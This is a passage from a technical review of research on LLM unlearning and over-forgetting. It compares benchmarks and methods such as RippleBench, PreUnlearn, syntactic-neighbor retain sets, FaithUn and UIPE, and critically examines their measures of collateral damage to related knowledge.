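The unlearned models do much worse on WMDP's questions than on RippleBench's questions about the nearest topics. An earlier draft of *RippleBench* found the gap even at distance zero, between WMDP's questions and new questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and conclude that unlearning is very localized, suppressing the test items much more than the concepts behind them. The gap looks smaller when they plot accuracy against vector similarity instead of rank, because ranking can exaggerate tiny differences in similarity.

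Part of the gap may come from the questions. In RippleBench, the correct answer is C for 44% of the questions and B for another 38%. A model that always chose C would score 44%, compared with 25% if the answers were evenly spread. Rinberg and colleagues say this bias doesn't affect comparisons between the original and unlearned models, because both answer the same questions. But the bias does change the score a model gets by guessing, and an unlearned model guesses more. The questions also differ in content, with WMDP testing specialist knowledge and RippleBench testing facts from encyclopedia articles. Comparing how far accuracy fell on each benchmark would be fairer than comparing the scores.

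Taken at face value, the results show that damage drops steeply right beside the test items, then declines slowly over a long distance. The earlier draft emphasized the steep drop and concluded that damage tracked whether a topic came from WMDP more closely than it tracked any continuous measure of distance. The later version, with about seven times as many distinct questions, reports a gradual recovery with distance for most methods. In both versions, immediate neighbors escape much of the suppression, while topics much further away still lose some accuracy.

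### Changing what the model forgets

RippleBench has a single target, so it cannot show whether the curve would differ for another target. *PreUnlearn* tests 100 forget sets. It groups Wikipedia passages into ten topics by embedding similarity and draws ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. It unlearns each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to be forgotten.

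After each run, they tested the model on the forget set, on other passages from the same topic, and on passages from the other nine topics. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error per token. A perplexity ratio of 2 means perplexity doubled. For both models and all three methods, the average ratio was highest on the forget set, lower on other passages from the same topic, and lowest on the other topics.

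To check the perplexity results, the researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages, but only for Llama unlearned with gradient ascent. The table gives both measures for that model and method, and its damage ratios come from the average perplexity ratios.

| Passages tested | Perplexity ratio | Damage ratio | Accuracy before, after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 1 | 61.4%, 52.1% | 9.3 |
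| Same topic | 3.80 | 0.81 | 57.9%, 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 0.54 | 59.0%, 56.2% | 2.9 |

The damage ratio compares the harm to some evaluation text $e$ with the harm to the forget set $f$:

$$\rho = \frac{\ln(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\ln(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}$$

The logarithm of each perplexity ratio is the added prediction error per token. The added error on text about the same topic was $\ln 3.80 / \ln 5.20 = 1.335/1.649 \approx 0.81$ times that on the text the model was supposed to forget, and for unrelated topics it was $\ln 2.42 / \ln 5.20 = 0.884/1.649 \approx 0.54$ times. A value of 0 would mean perfectly selective forgetting, and a value above 1 would mean that error rose more on the evaluation text than on the target. Both figures are ratios of averages, which may differ from the average ratio over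 the 100 forget sets.

The damage looks milder when measured by accuracy than by perplexity. The drop in accuracy on the same topic was 39% of the drop on the forget set, and the drop on other topics was 31%. The damage also fell off differently, mostly between the forget set and the rest of its topic, with only 0.7 points separating the same topic from other topics. This resembles the steep drop and shallow tail in RippleBench. The difference between the two measures suggests that much of the extra perplexity reflects worse prediction of text in general rather than lost facts. That would fit gradient ascent, which has no retain loss and can lead to collapse.

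Gradient ascent multiplied perplexity on the forget set by 12.85 on Qwen, while the other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, multiplied it by only 1.05 to 1.65. Changes this small make the damage ratio unstable. If perplexity on the forget set rises by 5%, a 2% rise on the evaluation text gives a ratio of 0.41 and a 3% rise gives 0.61.

### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Estimating the damage ratio in advance would let a developer find a safe forget set without unlearning every candidate. *PreUnlearn* trains regression models to make this estimate. Each model takes 80 numbers describing a forget set, an evaluation set and the relation between them, such as passage lengths, variety of vocabulary and how tightly the passages cluster. The numbers come from the texts and their embeddings, so calculating them doesn't require gradients or an unlearning run.

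The researchers trained three kinds of regression model and tested them on forget sets from topics left out of training. For each combination of language model and unlearning method, the best of the three explained between 53% and 87% of the variance in the damage ratio. On a tenth topic that they had set aside completely, the range was 58% to 89%. These figures overstate how well the predictions would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best of the three after seeing the results, and a developer would have to choose one beforehand. For gradient ascent on Qwen, a simple linear model explained 75% of the variance on the tenth topic, but a more flexible one explained only 26%.

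The paper reports inconsistent rank correlations between predicted and observed damage, the figures that matter most for choosing between forget sets. It first gives correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both language models. A later experiment on Llama, which the paper says used the same evaluation procedure, gives 0.54 for gradient ascent and 0.59 for UNDIAL. A developer could rank forget sets with some confidence if the correlation were near 0.9, but a correlation near 0.55 would only help flag the most suspicious ones.

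The most informative feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the evaluation set. The model predicted less damage when they were further apart. On Llama, this kind of distance alone gave a rank correlation of 0.43 for gradient ascent and 0.35 for NPO, compared with 0.54 and 0.56 when all the features were used. For UNDIAL, the extra features did not improve the correlation. Forget sets with longer passages tended to do more damage, as did those with more passages that closely resembled one another. Properties of the evaluation set mattered less than those of the forget set.

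### Method, forget set or source document

*RippleBench* attributes the curve to the unlearning method, while *PreUnlearn* stresses the forget set. These claims are compatible. The method strongly affects how much damage occurs, as the contrast between gradient ascent and NPO shows, and within one method, the forget set affects where the damage occurs. In topic averages for NPO and UNDIAL on Llama, forgetting some topics did wider damage than forgetting others, and some topics were easier to damage.

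How much the choice of forget set matters is less certain. *PreUnlearn* reports that damage under gradient ascent on Llama varied by a factor of 2.15 across the 100 forget sets. But the paper also uses 2.15 for the spread between the forget set and other topics, where it equals 5.20 divided by 2.42, so one of the two uses may be a mistake. The regression results are better evidence that forget sets differ, since regression models trained on some topics could partly predict the damage from forgetting others.

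In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to make models forget claims from scientific papers. They wrote differently worded questions about each claim, divided the questions into two sets, then unlearned one set and tested both. Forgetting mostly stayed within the unlearned set, but for some papers the model also made errors on the other set. This pattern held across three methods and whichever set they unlearned, so they conclude that the spillover depends on the paper the claim comes from. In most of their comparisons, the papers with spillover had fewer citations. They attribute this to models seeing little-cited papers in fewer texts during training, which makes knowledge of those papers easier to disturb.

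Both sets of questions concern the same claims, so this spillover is forgetting that reaches further into the target, as a developer would want, rather than over-forgetting. The evidence that it depends on the paper is weak. The analysis treats errors after unlearning as forgetting, although the original model already made some. In one experiment, Paul and colleagues used NPO with a retain loss on the first set of questions from computer science papers. OLMo-3-7B then answered 89.6% of the second set exactly right, compared with 89.2% before unlearning. That run showed no spillover on average, so many of the errors on the second set may predate unlearning. The number of questions per paper could also skew the result. The ten papers that most often produced errors averaged 28 questions each, and a paper with more questions has more chances to show an error in both sets.

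The study's retained papers are more directly relevant to over-forgetting because each is cited by one of the forgotten papers and was chosen for its similarity to it. Two retained papers were among the most error-prone in all six combinations of method and question set, and four more were in five of the six. This suggests that some neighbors are fragile whatever the method, though Paul and colleagues think the question design is partly responsible. The original model missed 9.2% of the retained questions, and it missed 13.9% after NPO with a retain loss, so here too, some of the errors, up to two-thirds, could predate unlearning.

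Of the three effects, that of the unlearning method therefore has the strongest evidence, followed by that of the distance between the forget set and the tested text. The role of the source document remains a hypothesis until someone tests it using only questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning.

### What embedding distance leaves out

Articles at the same rank can differ in how closely they relate to their subjects. Wikipedia has so many articles on viruses that the 400th closest to influenza may still be about a related subject, whereas the 50th closest to the Hadza people of Tanzania may not be. Averaging over hundreds of seed topics mixes these cases at the same point on the curve. Words with several meanings can also place unrelated articles near the top of the ranking. The article closest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about a band's album, and "Orange (colour)"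 is also in the top seven.

The same article can also appear at several distances. Rinberg and colleagues ranked articles separately for each seed topic, and the average question appears in the data almost eight times. An article could be 600th on the list for one seed topic and third for another. Since the models unlearned all of the biology together, damage due to the second seed topic would also count as damage at distance 600. This makes the tail of the curve look higher than it should. Using each article's distance to its nearest seed topic would fix the problem. Rinberg and colleagues mentioned this option but chose the simpler average.

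*PreUnlearn* avoids ranks, but its topics are unusually distinct. The researchers discarded passages that the clustering program couldn't clearly assign to a group. Those might include passages that connect two topics, where the boundary between the target and its neighbors is hardest to draw.

A more basic limit is that these distances compare texts, while the damage happens inside a model, where two passages on different subjects may depend on some of the same parameters. *What Should LLMs Forget* measures closeness in representation space instead and also finds that damage is local, with retained examples nearer to the forget set losing more. *PrivUn* (2026) studies personal data and finds that the damage from forgetting one person does not follow relationships such as those between relatives or colleagues, and spreads even between people with no connection. Gradient similarity did predict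 the damage, with a correlation of 0.55 under NPO, but this accounts for only about 31% of the variation.

Measuring distance between articles also hides differences between facts in the same article. An article about the space shuttle Challenger would cover both its first flight and its breakup, and RippleBench would place questions about both at the same distance from the disaster.

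## Damage to questions that only share the wording

Distances between articles reflect their subjects, but questions can also be similar in wording. "When was J. K. Rowling born?" and "When was Nelson Mandela born?" differ only in the name, and the two people have no particular connection. In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) tested how making a model forget the answer to one question affects its answers to others with similar wording. They found that this damages those answers more than answers to questions about people with close ties to the target.

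### Three kinds of neighbor

Suppose a model must forget Rowling. A domain neighbor is someone in the same profession, such as Mark Twain. An entity neighbor is someone directly linked to the target, such as Emma Watson, who starred in the Harry Potter films. Chang and Lee require that the two people's Wikipedia pages link to each other. A syntactic neighbor is a question with the same form as questions in the forget set, whoever it is about. In the paper's example, the unlearned model still correctly names the river Twain worked on as a steamboat pilot, but it gives Mandela's date of birth as June 10, 1930 instead of July 18, 1918.

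Chang and Lee build the set of syntactic neighbors in five steps:

1. GPT-4o replaces the names, dates, organizations, titles and awards in each forget-set question with a placeholder, X.
2. They calculate how similar each pair of masked questions is.
3. They group questions whose similarity is at least 0.75 and keep groups of three or more.
4. They fill each group's template with new entities that appear in none of the other sets.
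5. They put the new questions to the original model and keep those it answers correctly.

The similarity of two masked questions $s_1$ and $s_2$ is

$$\text{sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $|s|$ is the length of a question in characters and $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one question into the other. The Rowling and Mandela questions both become "When was X born?", so their similarity is 1. Turning that template into "Where was X born?" takes two edits, and the longer question has 17 characters, so the similarity is $1 - 2/17 \approx 0.88$. That is well above the threshold, although one question asks for a date and the other for a place. "In which year was X born?" asks for much the same thing as the original template, but it takes 11 edits and has 25 characters, for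 a similarity of only 0.56.

The formula therefore measures shared characters, which only roughly indicate shared grammar. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to TOFU alongside two measures based on parts of speech and parse trees. By all three measures, the same one of two question sets was closer in form to the target questions, so this imprecision may not matter much in practice.

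### Which neighbors lose most

Chang and Lee used 150 questions in their main experiment to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget ten famous people. They tested the model on 150 domain-neighbor, 182 entity-neighbor and 212 syntactic-neighbor questions. The domain and entity questions had a similarity of at most 0.4 to the forget set, so they shared little of its wording.

Chang and Lee compared gradient ascent, NPO, refusal training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" over its original answer. None of the four used a retain loss in this comparison. They tuned the learning rate and length of training so that all four methods forgot the target about equally well.

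Their measure of utility is the average of four scores between 0 and 1. These cover word overlap with the correct answer, the probability of the correct answer, the similarity in meaning between the model's answers before and after unlearning, and whether the new answer follows logically from the correct one. The relative utility drop is the loss as a share of the starting value:

$$\text{RUD} = \frac{U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}} \times 100$$

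Gradient ascent, for example, reduced utility on the syntactic neighbors by 51.3%, from 0.770 to 0.375. The table shows the drops for all four methods, calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix.

| Method | Domain neighbors | Entity neighbors | Syntactic neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.9% | 42.3% | 51.3% |
| NPO | 42.8% | 42.8% | 51.9% |
| Refusal training | 73.9% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
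| DPO | 70.0% | 76.0% | 82.5% |

Syntactic neighbors lost the most utility under every method, 3.5 to 9.1 points more than the next-worst set. They also lost the most in all eight runs in which Chang and Lee varied the training settings. Losses for domain and entity neighbors were within two points of each other except under DPO, so a direct link to the target made little difference. Both of these sets still lost at least 42% of their utility, so the damage was severe even without shared wording.

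The second experiment, which had no entity neighbors, used TOFU and a Llama-2-7B model that had to forget two invented authors. Chang and Lee write that syntactic neighbors again lost the most, but the scores in their appendix, as labeled, show domain neighbors losing more under gradient ascent (41.9% against 35.2%), refusal training (70.5% against 64.2%) and DPO (54.9% against 41.8%), with a tie under NPO. Swapped column labels would explain the conflict. Each set also has only 34 questions, so the evidence that syntactic neighbors lose the most rests on the experiment with real people.

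### Rewording the questions

Rewording the questions did not remove the extra damage to syntactic neighbors, although it might be expected to if shared wording causes that damage. Chang and Lee had GPT-4o paraphrase the neighbor questions and kept three paraphrases of each that the original model could answer. Under gradient ascent, the paraphrased syntactic neighbors lost 55.8% and the other neighbors lost 49.3%. The gap was 8.7 points under NPO and between 2 and 3.5 points under refusal training and DPO.

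These gaps mostly reflect different starting points. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.702 on the paraphrased syntactic neighbors and 0.617 on the others. After gradient ascent it scored 0.310 and 0.313, and the scores were nearly level under the other methods too. A set that starts higher and ends at the same level loses a larger share of its score, even if it isn't especially fragile. Different starting points don't explain the main result, where the syntactic neighbors started highest and still ended lowest under all four methods. But they do mean that the paraphrase test provides little evidence about whether the damage survives rewording.

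Chang and Lee take the persistent gap as a sign that the model is also sensitive to meaning. That is plausible, because syntactic neighbors share more than wording with the forget set. The Mandela and Rowling questions both ask for a date of birth, as does the reworded question "What is Nelson Mandela's date of birth?" Unlearning may therefore weaken the model's ability to recall birth dates, however the question is worded. To separate the two explanations, one could compare questions that share the template but ask for another kind of fact with questions that ask for the same kind of fact in different words.

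### Gradient norms

Chang and Lee looked for a possible mechanism in the gradients. They ran gradient ascent on a group of similarly worded questions and, at each step, measured the size of the gradient for other questions, some similar in form and some different. They used the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The norm started higher for the similar questions and rose more steeply over about seven steps.

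This is weak evidence that the updates spread through shared wording. The gradient of the ordinary training loss tends to grow as the correct answer becomes less probable, so the steeper rise may only show that the model is losing those answers faster. A large gradient for the Mandela question also doesn't mean that a step taken to forget Rowling will hurt it, because that depends on how the directions of the two gradients line up. Yoon and colleagues did measure alignment, in models that had already unlearned some of TOFU's authors. The gradients and representations of the target questions were closer to those of questions of the same form about other authors than to those of differently worded questions about the target authors.

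### Which neighbors to train on

The finding is useful in practice if it helps developers choose a retain set. Chang and Lee trained with each of the three kinds of neighbor in turn and tested on all three, for nine combinations. They ran these once with the ordinary training loss on the retain set and once with a KL penalty. The figures below are relative utility drops averaged over the four methods. They come from the appendix scores, which differ from the paper's chart in a few cells. The first row shows the drops with no retain set, averaged from the main experiment.

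| Retain set and loss | Tested on domain | Tested on entity | Tested on syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 58.3% | 65.8% |
| Domain, ordinary loss | 55.1% | 57.3% | 61.9% |
| Entity, ordinary loss | 50.1% | 50.2% | 61.0% |
| Syntactic, ordinary loss | 50.2% | 53.7% | 46.8% |
| Domain, KL | 62.1% | 59.4% | 63.9% |
| Entity, KL | 62.0% | 59.6% | 67.4% |
| Syntactic, KL | 53.7% | 53.8% | 58.3% |

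Syntactic neighbors dropped least when the model trained on them. With the ordinary loss, they dropped 14.7 points less than their average drop with the other two retain sets, and with the KL penalty, 7.35 points less. Domain neighbors, however, dropped more when the model trained on them than when it trained on either of the other sets.

Syntactic neighbors were also a good retain set for protecting the other neighbor groups. With the KL penalty, they gave the smallest performance drops on all three test sets. With the ordinary loss, entity neighbors were slightly better at protecting entity neighbors, and the two retain sets protected domain neighbors equally well. Under the KL penalty, training on domain or entity neighbors led to larger drops on both of those groups than using no retain set, although small differences in how much the models forgot may account for some of that.

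The advantage of syntactic neighbors averaged 14.7 points but varied widely between methods. It was about 35 points with gradient ascent, 15 with refusal training and 11 with DPO, while with NPO syntactic neighbors did 2 points worse than the alternatives. Even with the best combination in the table, the model lost nearly half its utility on the protected questions.

### Whether wording matters more than topic

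Chang and Lee conclude that similar wording may spread the damage more than a shared profession or a direct link to the target. In their main comparison, performance fell somewhat more on questions with familiar wording and unrelated subjects than on questions with related subjects and unfamiliar wording. Estimating the two effects separately would also require questions with both similarities, such as "When was Mark Twain born?", and questions with neither.

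Chang and Lee tested whether the subject of a question matters when the wording is familiar, using questions about people, companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. Questions about people lost the least utility, even though all the unlearning targets were people. After refusal training they lost 77%, while the other categories lost 86–91%. After gradient ascent the figures were 51% and 79–84%, but the appendix lists the same four non-human scores for NPO, so at least one of these rows is probably a copying mistake. The original model also did worse on the non-human questions, and facts it knew less well may have been easier to disturb.

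Which questions are damaged more can also depend on the test. In SUITE, Peleg and colleagues found that accuracy fell less on questions that shared only their form with the forget set than on questions about the shuttle Challenger itself, when training protected neither group.

The makeup of the forget set may explain part of the difference. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling (2025)*, which adopts Chang and Lee's syntactic neighbors, links the effect to unlearning from questions and answers. Such a forget set can ask the same question about many people in almost the same words, so unlearning trains the model against the template many times but against each person's facts only a few times. Chang and Lee's procedure selects these repeated templates because it ignores any that occur fewer than three times. Their syntactic neighbors therefore measure damage to questions in the forget set's most repetitive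 forms. A question that resembles only one item in the forget set might be damaged much less.

Yoon and colleagues tested the effect of repetition more directly. They used TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name, whose answers often begin "The full name of the author is". As unlearning went on, the model's prediction error rose more on this stock phrasing than on the names. When the researchers supplied the phrasing as the start of the answer, the model completed it with the supposedly forgotten name about 90% of the time. Answers about other authors begin the same way, so a model that has learned to avoid the phrasing will probably do worse on them too.

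They then had GPT-4o rewrite the forget-set questions in varied forms. For example, a question that asked for a geology author's full name was changed to open with the author's date of birth and end with "do you happen to know their name?" The facts to forget stayed the same, and the wording of the answers also stayed the same in the published examples. With the rewritten questions, the average score after unlearning rose from 0.161 to 0.313 on retained authors and from 0.401 to 0.485 on real authors. The score on world facts hardly changed, going from 0.606 to 0.610.

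This is the best evidence that repeated templates cause over-forgetting, because it changes the wording of the forget set but not its content. Some of the benefit is indirect, since the varied questions also made the model forget in fewer steps, which left less time for damage. The retained authors still score low, at 0.313, so repetition accounts for only part of their loss.

It is unclear how far the finding extends beyond these experiments. Chang and Lee did not study hazardous knowledge or copyrighted text, and forget sets made of articles or book passages repeat few question templates. Their models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they caution that larger ones may respond differently. A larger model might better separate the form of a question from its subject, which would reduce the damage to syntactic neighbors, but none of these experiments tested this.

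## Facts that the target shares with others or that follow from it

The neighbors in the previous sections were clearly outside the target. A model made to forget Rowling, for example, should still know Mandela's date of birth. Other facts are harder to classify. A fact may appear both in a document the model should forget and in one it should keep, it may name both the target and another person, or it may let someone work out the forgotten fact. Researchers disagree about whether losing such a fact counts as over-forgetting because they define the target in incompatible ways.

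### Facts in both forgotten and retained documents

Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove its report of an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. A model retrained without the report would still learn the main facts from Wikipedia. By the retraining standard, then, the unlearned model should keep those facts and lose only what the report alone contained.

In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and books. They used a model trained to extract facts from text as subject-relation-object triples, and looked for triples that occurred in both the forget set and the retain set. Of the 24,763 facts they found in the news forget set, 31.7% were also in the retain set. For the books, it was 33.7% of 41,123 facts.

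These counts are rough. Jiang and colleagues point out that identical triples can mean different things in different contexts. Exact matching also misses shared facts that the two texts express through different relations, and some matches may be common knowledge, such as which country a city is in.

The shared facts distort MUSE's test of forgetting, because it counts correct answers about the forget set as leftover knowledge. Including these facts raised the ROUGE score for leftover knowledge from 19.7% to 26.1%, and a score based on the meaning of the answers from 32.4% to 35.2%. The test therefore underrates how well a method forgets if it rightly keeps the shared facts, and overrates it if it erases them.

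*DUSK* (2026), a benchmark published in the Findings of the ACL, builds this overlap into its data. Its sets of documents describe the same material in different styles, with some facts in every set and others in only one. A model that unlearns one set should lose the facts unique to that set and keep the shared ones. The benchmark applies seven metrics to nine unlearning methods. Most methods removed the wording of the forgotten documents but often failed to remove the unique facts without damaging the shared ones.

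If the developer instead wants to remove a topic wherever the model learned it, as in the Harry Potter work described earlier, a second source for a fact is no reason to keep it.

### Questions that depend on the target fact

*FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates questions by whether answering them requires the forgotten fact. A model made to forget that Tom Cruise is a US citizen should also fail to say which continent Cruise's country is in, since the answer depends on both that fact and the fact that the United States is in North America. It should still be able to name Andy Warhol's country of citizenship, although that answer is also the United States.

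Write $\kappa_f$ for the set of triples behind the forget-set questions and $\kappa_j$ for the triples behind some other question $q_j$ that the original model answered correctly. Let $M(q_j)$ be 1 if the unlearned model still answers it correctly and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues call unlearning superficial if

$$(\kappa_f \cap \kappa_j \neq \varnothing \;\wedge\; M(q_j)=1)\;\vee\;(\kappa_f \cap \kappa_j = \varnothing \;\wedge\; M(q_j)=0)$$

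The first half of the definition describes under-forgetting, and the second half describes over-forgetting. If the definition were applied literally, one wrong answer to an unrelated question would be enough to make a method superficial, so the benchmark reports accuracy on groups of questions instead.

FaithUn has 664 base questions about 200 famous people, built from 19 relations in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each base question has three paraphrases, for 1,992 in all. The dataset also has 1,714 multi-hop questions, which combine the base fact with a second one, and 4,671 questions about other subjects that have the same answer. Training uses plain questions, but the test is multiple choice, which makes retained knowledge easier to detect.

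Yang and colleagues found that existing methods did not unlearn faithfully. They attribute this largely to a shortcut in which the model learns to lower the probability of the answer "U.S.A." for any question. The same-answer questions should detect this shortcut, but they may also detect damage caused by shared form. The Cruise and Warhol questions have the same form as well as the same answer, and Chang and Lee found heavy damage to questions that share only their form.

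The multi-hop score averages the error rate on multi-hop questions about facts the model was meant to forget with the accuracy on multi-hop questions about other facts. The score is therefore 50 whenever accuracy is the same in both groups. A model that forgot nothing and answers every question correctly gets 50, and so does a model that guesses among three options and is right 33% of the time. The benchmark's other scores would differ between these two models.

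KLUE, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, tries to avoid the shortcut by updating only selected neurons, which here means single components of the model's internal activations. For each neuron $i$ it computes

$$A_i = \max_l \left[\, h_i^l \, \frac{\partial P(a|q)}{\partial h_i^l} \,\right]$$

where $h_i^l$ is the neuron's activation at token $l$ of the input and $P(a|q)$ is the probability of the correct answer. The product estimates how much of that probability would disappear if the activation were zero. A high score may only mean that the neuron promotes "U.S.A." in any context, so KLUE uses unrelated contexts to find such neurons and exclude them. It then updates the neurons that remain, training on examples the model has not yet forgotten. KLUE did significantly better than the existing methods on FaithUn.

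The definition is ambiguous when a fact names two people. Wikidata's triples have a direction, so "Prince's sister is Tyka Nelson" and "Tyka Nelson's brother is Prince" are different triples. If only the first is in the forget set, the rule, read literally, requires the model to keep the second. A user could then recover the forgotten fact by asking about Nelson. But if the model forgets both, it also loses a fact about Nelson, who was not the target. RWKU has the same ambiguity, since "Stephen King wrote *The Shining*" is a fact about both King and the book.

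### Inferring the target from other facts

FaithUn covers questions whose answers depend on the forgotten fact. A model may also retain facts from which the forgotten fact follows. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They argue that a fact is unlearned only if a capable adversary cannot infer it from the knowledge the model retains.

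Their test starts from a target triple and uses YAGO3-10, a database of over a million facts, to suggest related ones. They ask the model about each suggested fact, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options, and keep those that it affirms with enough confidence. These form a graph of paths, each at most three facts long, from the target's subject to its object. A second language model, o4-mini, reads the graph and rates from 0 to 5 how surely the target follows. Write $f(G)$ for the rating before unlearning and $f(G')$ for the rating after. The effectiveness score is the average of

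$$\frac{f(G)-f(G')}{f(G)}$$

over 200 targets. A score of 1 means that the judge can no longer infer any of the targets, and 0 means no change on average. Wei and colleagues compare this with a direct score, for which the judge sees only the target triple and the model's confidence in it.

The table gives some of their results for gradient ascent and NPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Support kept" is the share of the original graph that remains after unlearning. "Locality" is the share of other nearby facts on which the model gives the same answer as before.

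| Model, forget-set format and method | Direct score | Score with related facts | Support kept | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sentences, gradient ascent | 0.157 | 0.076 | 0.257 | 0.951 |
| Llama, questions, gradient ascent | 0.796 | 0.622 | 0.270 | 0.262 |
| Llama, questions, NPO with LoRA | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| Qwen, sentences, NPO with LoRA | 0.389 | 0.244 | 0.651 | 0.943 |
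| Qwen, questions, gradient ascent | 0.890 | 0.816 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Qwen, questions, gradient ascent with LoRA | 0.474 | 0.289 | 0.630 | 0.929 |

Unlearning looks less effective when the judge is given the related facts. Wei and colleagues report that the score fell by at least 20% in most of their 40 comparisons and by more than 30% in over half. These percentages can exaggerate the gap when the direct score is close to zero, and in most of the comparisons the two scores differ by less than 0.1.

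One case shows how the inference works. After unlearning, Llama was no longer confident that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these two facts. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since an architect can work for a company without designing all of its buildings. The entropy of the model's answers (a measure of uncertainty) also rose about fourfold for both supporting facts, so the unlearning had affected them without erasing them.

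Wei and colleagues also observe that when locality is at least 0.8, the supporting facts remain largely intact. This fits most of the Qwen results but not all of the Llama results. With NPO and LoRA, Llama gave the same answers as before on 94% of the other nearby facts but lost 94% of the supporting graph. Part of that locality may be easy to achieve, because a fact counts as preserved if the model answers "Unknown" both before and after unlearning.

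Wei and colleagues exclude the supporting facts from the locality score because they want the model to forget enough of them to block the inference. The same NPO run would count as severe over-forgetting on a neighbor test that included those facts.

### Four facts about a patient

The conflict appears in a small example of four facts, where the developer wants the model to forget the first. The first three come from *UIPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and the fourth adds another patient.

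| Fact | Rule of direct deletion | Rule of no inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. John has diabetes. | Forget | Forget |
| 2. John needs regular insulin. | Keep | Forget this or fact 3 |
| 3. Insulin is a standard treatment for diabetes. | Keep | Forget this or fact 2 |
| 4. Mary has diabetes. | Keep | Keep |

Under both direct deletion and FaithUn's definition, the model must forget only the first of these four facts, because none of the others contains the forgotten triple. Under the rule of no inference, it must also forget the second or the third, since together they point to John's diagnosis. A method that follows this rule perfectly is therefore superficial by FaithUn's definition, because it removes a fact that the definition would keep.

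It would also do badly on an ordinary neighbor test. If the test covered facts 2, 3 and 4, the method would lose one of the three, a drop of 33 points. A method that kept the fact about John's insulin but accidentally forgot Mary's diagnosis would get the same score.

Forgetting fact 3, what insulin is for, would harm the model's answers to questions about diabetes. It would also do little for John's privacy, because most people who learned that he takes insulin would guess the diagnosis themselves. Only removing fact 2, that John takes insulin, would be effective here. Wei and colleagues' test would not reveal this, because their judge may use only the facts in the graph. A method could therefore score well by erasing the general medical fact, and the locality score would not register the damage because it excludes supporting facts.

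The more clues the model knows, the more it has to forget. If it also knows that John checks his blood sugar every morning and sees an endocrinologist, forgetting the insulin is not enough. Each clue only suggests the diagnosis, so the developer also has to decide how likely an inference must be before it counts. Wei and colleagues set a threshold $\gamma$ on the judge's rating, and a stricter threshold requires the model to forget more.

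### Removing related facts on purpose

Wang and colleagues take the side of no inference and try to remove related knowledge deliberately. They first tested whether such knowledge interferes with forgetting. GPT-4 invented 12 people with ten private attributes each and wrote two question–answer pairs per attribute, one stating the fact to be forgotten and one giving a clue to it. They then used gradient ascent on three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat:

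- The first learned both the facts and the clues, and had to forget only the facts.
- The second learned only the facts, and had to forget them.
- The third learned both and had to forget both.

Unlearning worked less well on the first model than on the second, and better on the third than on the first. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first model was reconstructing the forgotten facts from the clues. Differences in the amount of training may explain the results more simply. The first model was trained on twice as much material about each person as the second, which may have made the facts harder to remove, and the third had twice as many examples to forget. A control with extra facts about each person that give no clue to the forgotten ones would help distinguish between these explanations.

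Developers seldom have a list of every related fact, so UIPE tries to reach them without one. Wang and colleagues noticed that when the first model forgot the facts, it also partly forgot the clues. UIPE exaggerates this effect. If ordinary unlearning moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta + v$, UIPE moves them further in the same direction, to

$$\theta + (1+\alpha)\,v$$

where the developer chooses $\alpha$. The method depends on the assumption that logically related facts have similar gradients, so that a longer step against one also weakens the others.

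The longer step also weakens any other fact whose gradient is similar. Setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles any movement against Mary's diagnosis along with the movement against John's insulin. If gradients generally follow wording more closely than subject, as Yoon and colleagues found in TOFU, UIPE will affect questions that are only worded like the target before it affects some of the facts that imply it.

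In the experiment with invented people, applying UIPE after gradient ascent lowered the model's scores on both the facts and the clues, with a slight loss on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so it doesn't measure whether the model lost facts about other people. On TOFU, UIPE helped most when the model had to forget only 1% of the authors. At 10%, it gave slight improvements for three methods and none for gradient ascent with a KL penalty. Under plain gradient ascent, raising $\alpha$ first improved forgetting and then made it worse. Wang and colleagues think the decline was probably due to over-forgetting. These results show a better trade-off on the benchmark, but they don't test whether UIPE blocks inference, because TOFU has no set of clues from which the forgotten facts follow.

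*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) is more selective about which facts to remove. Its method searches the model's answers and internal representations for chains of facts that lead to the target, and combines them in a graph weighted by confidence. It then computes a minimum cut, the lowest-weight set of connections whose removal breaks every chain, and an existing unlearning method can remove the facts in that set. The paper reports much deeper forgetting than with methods that remove only the target, with general utility preserved.

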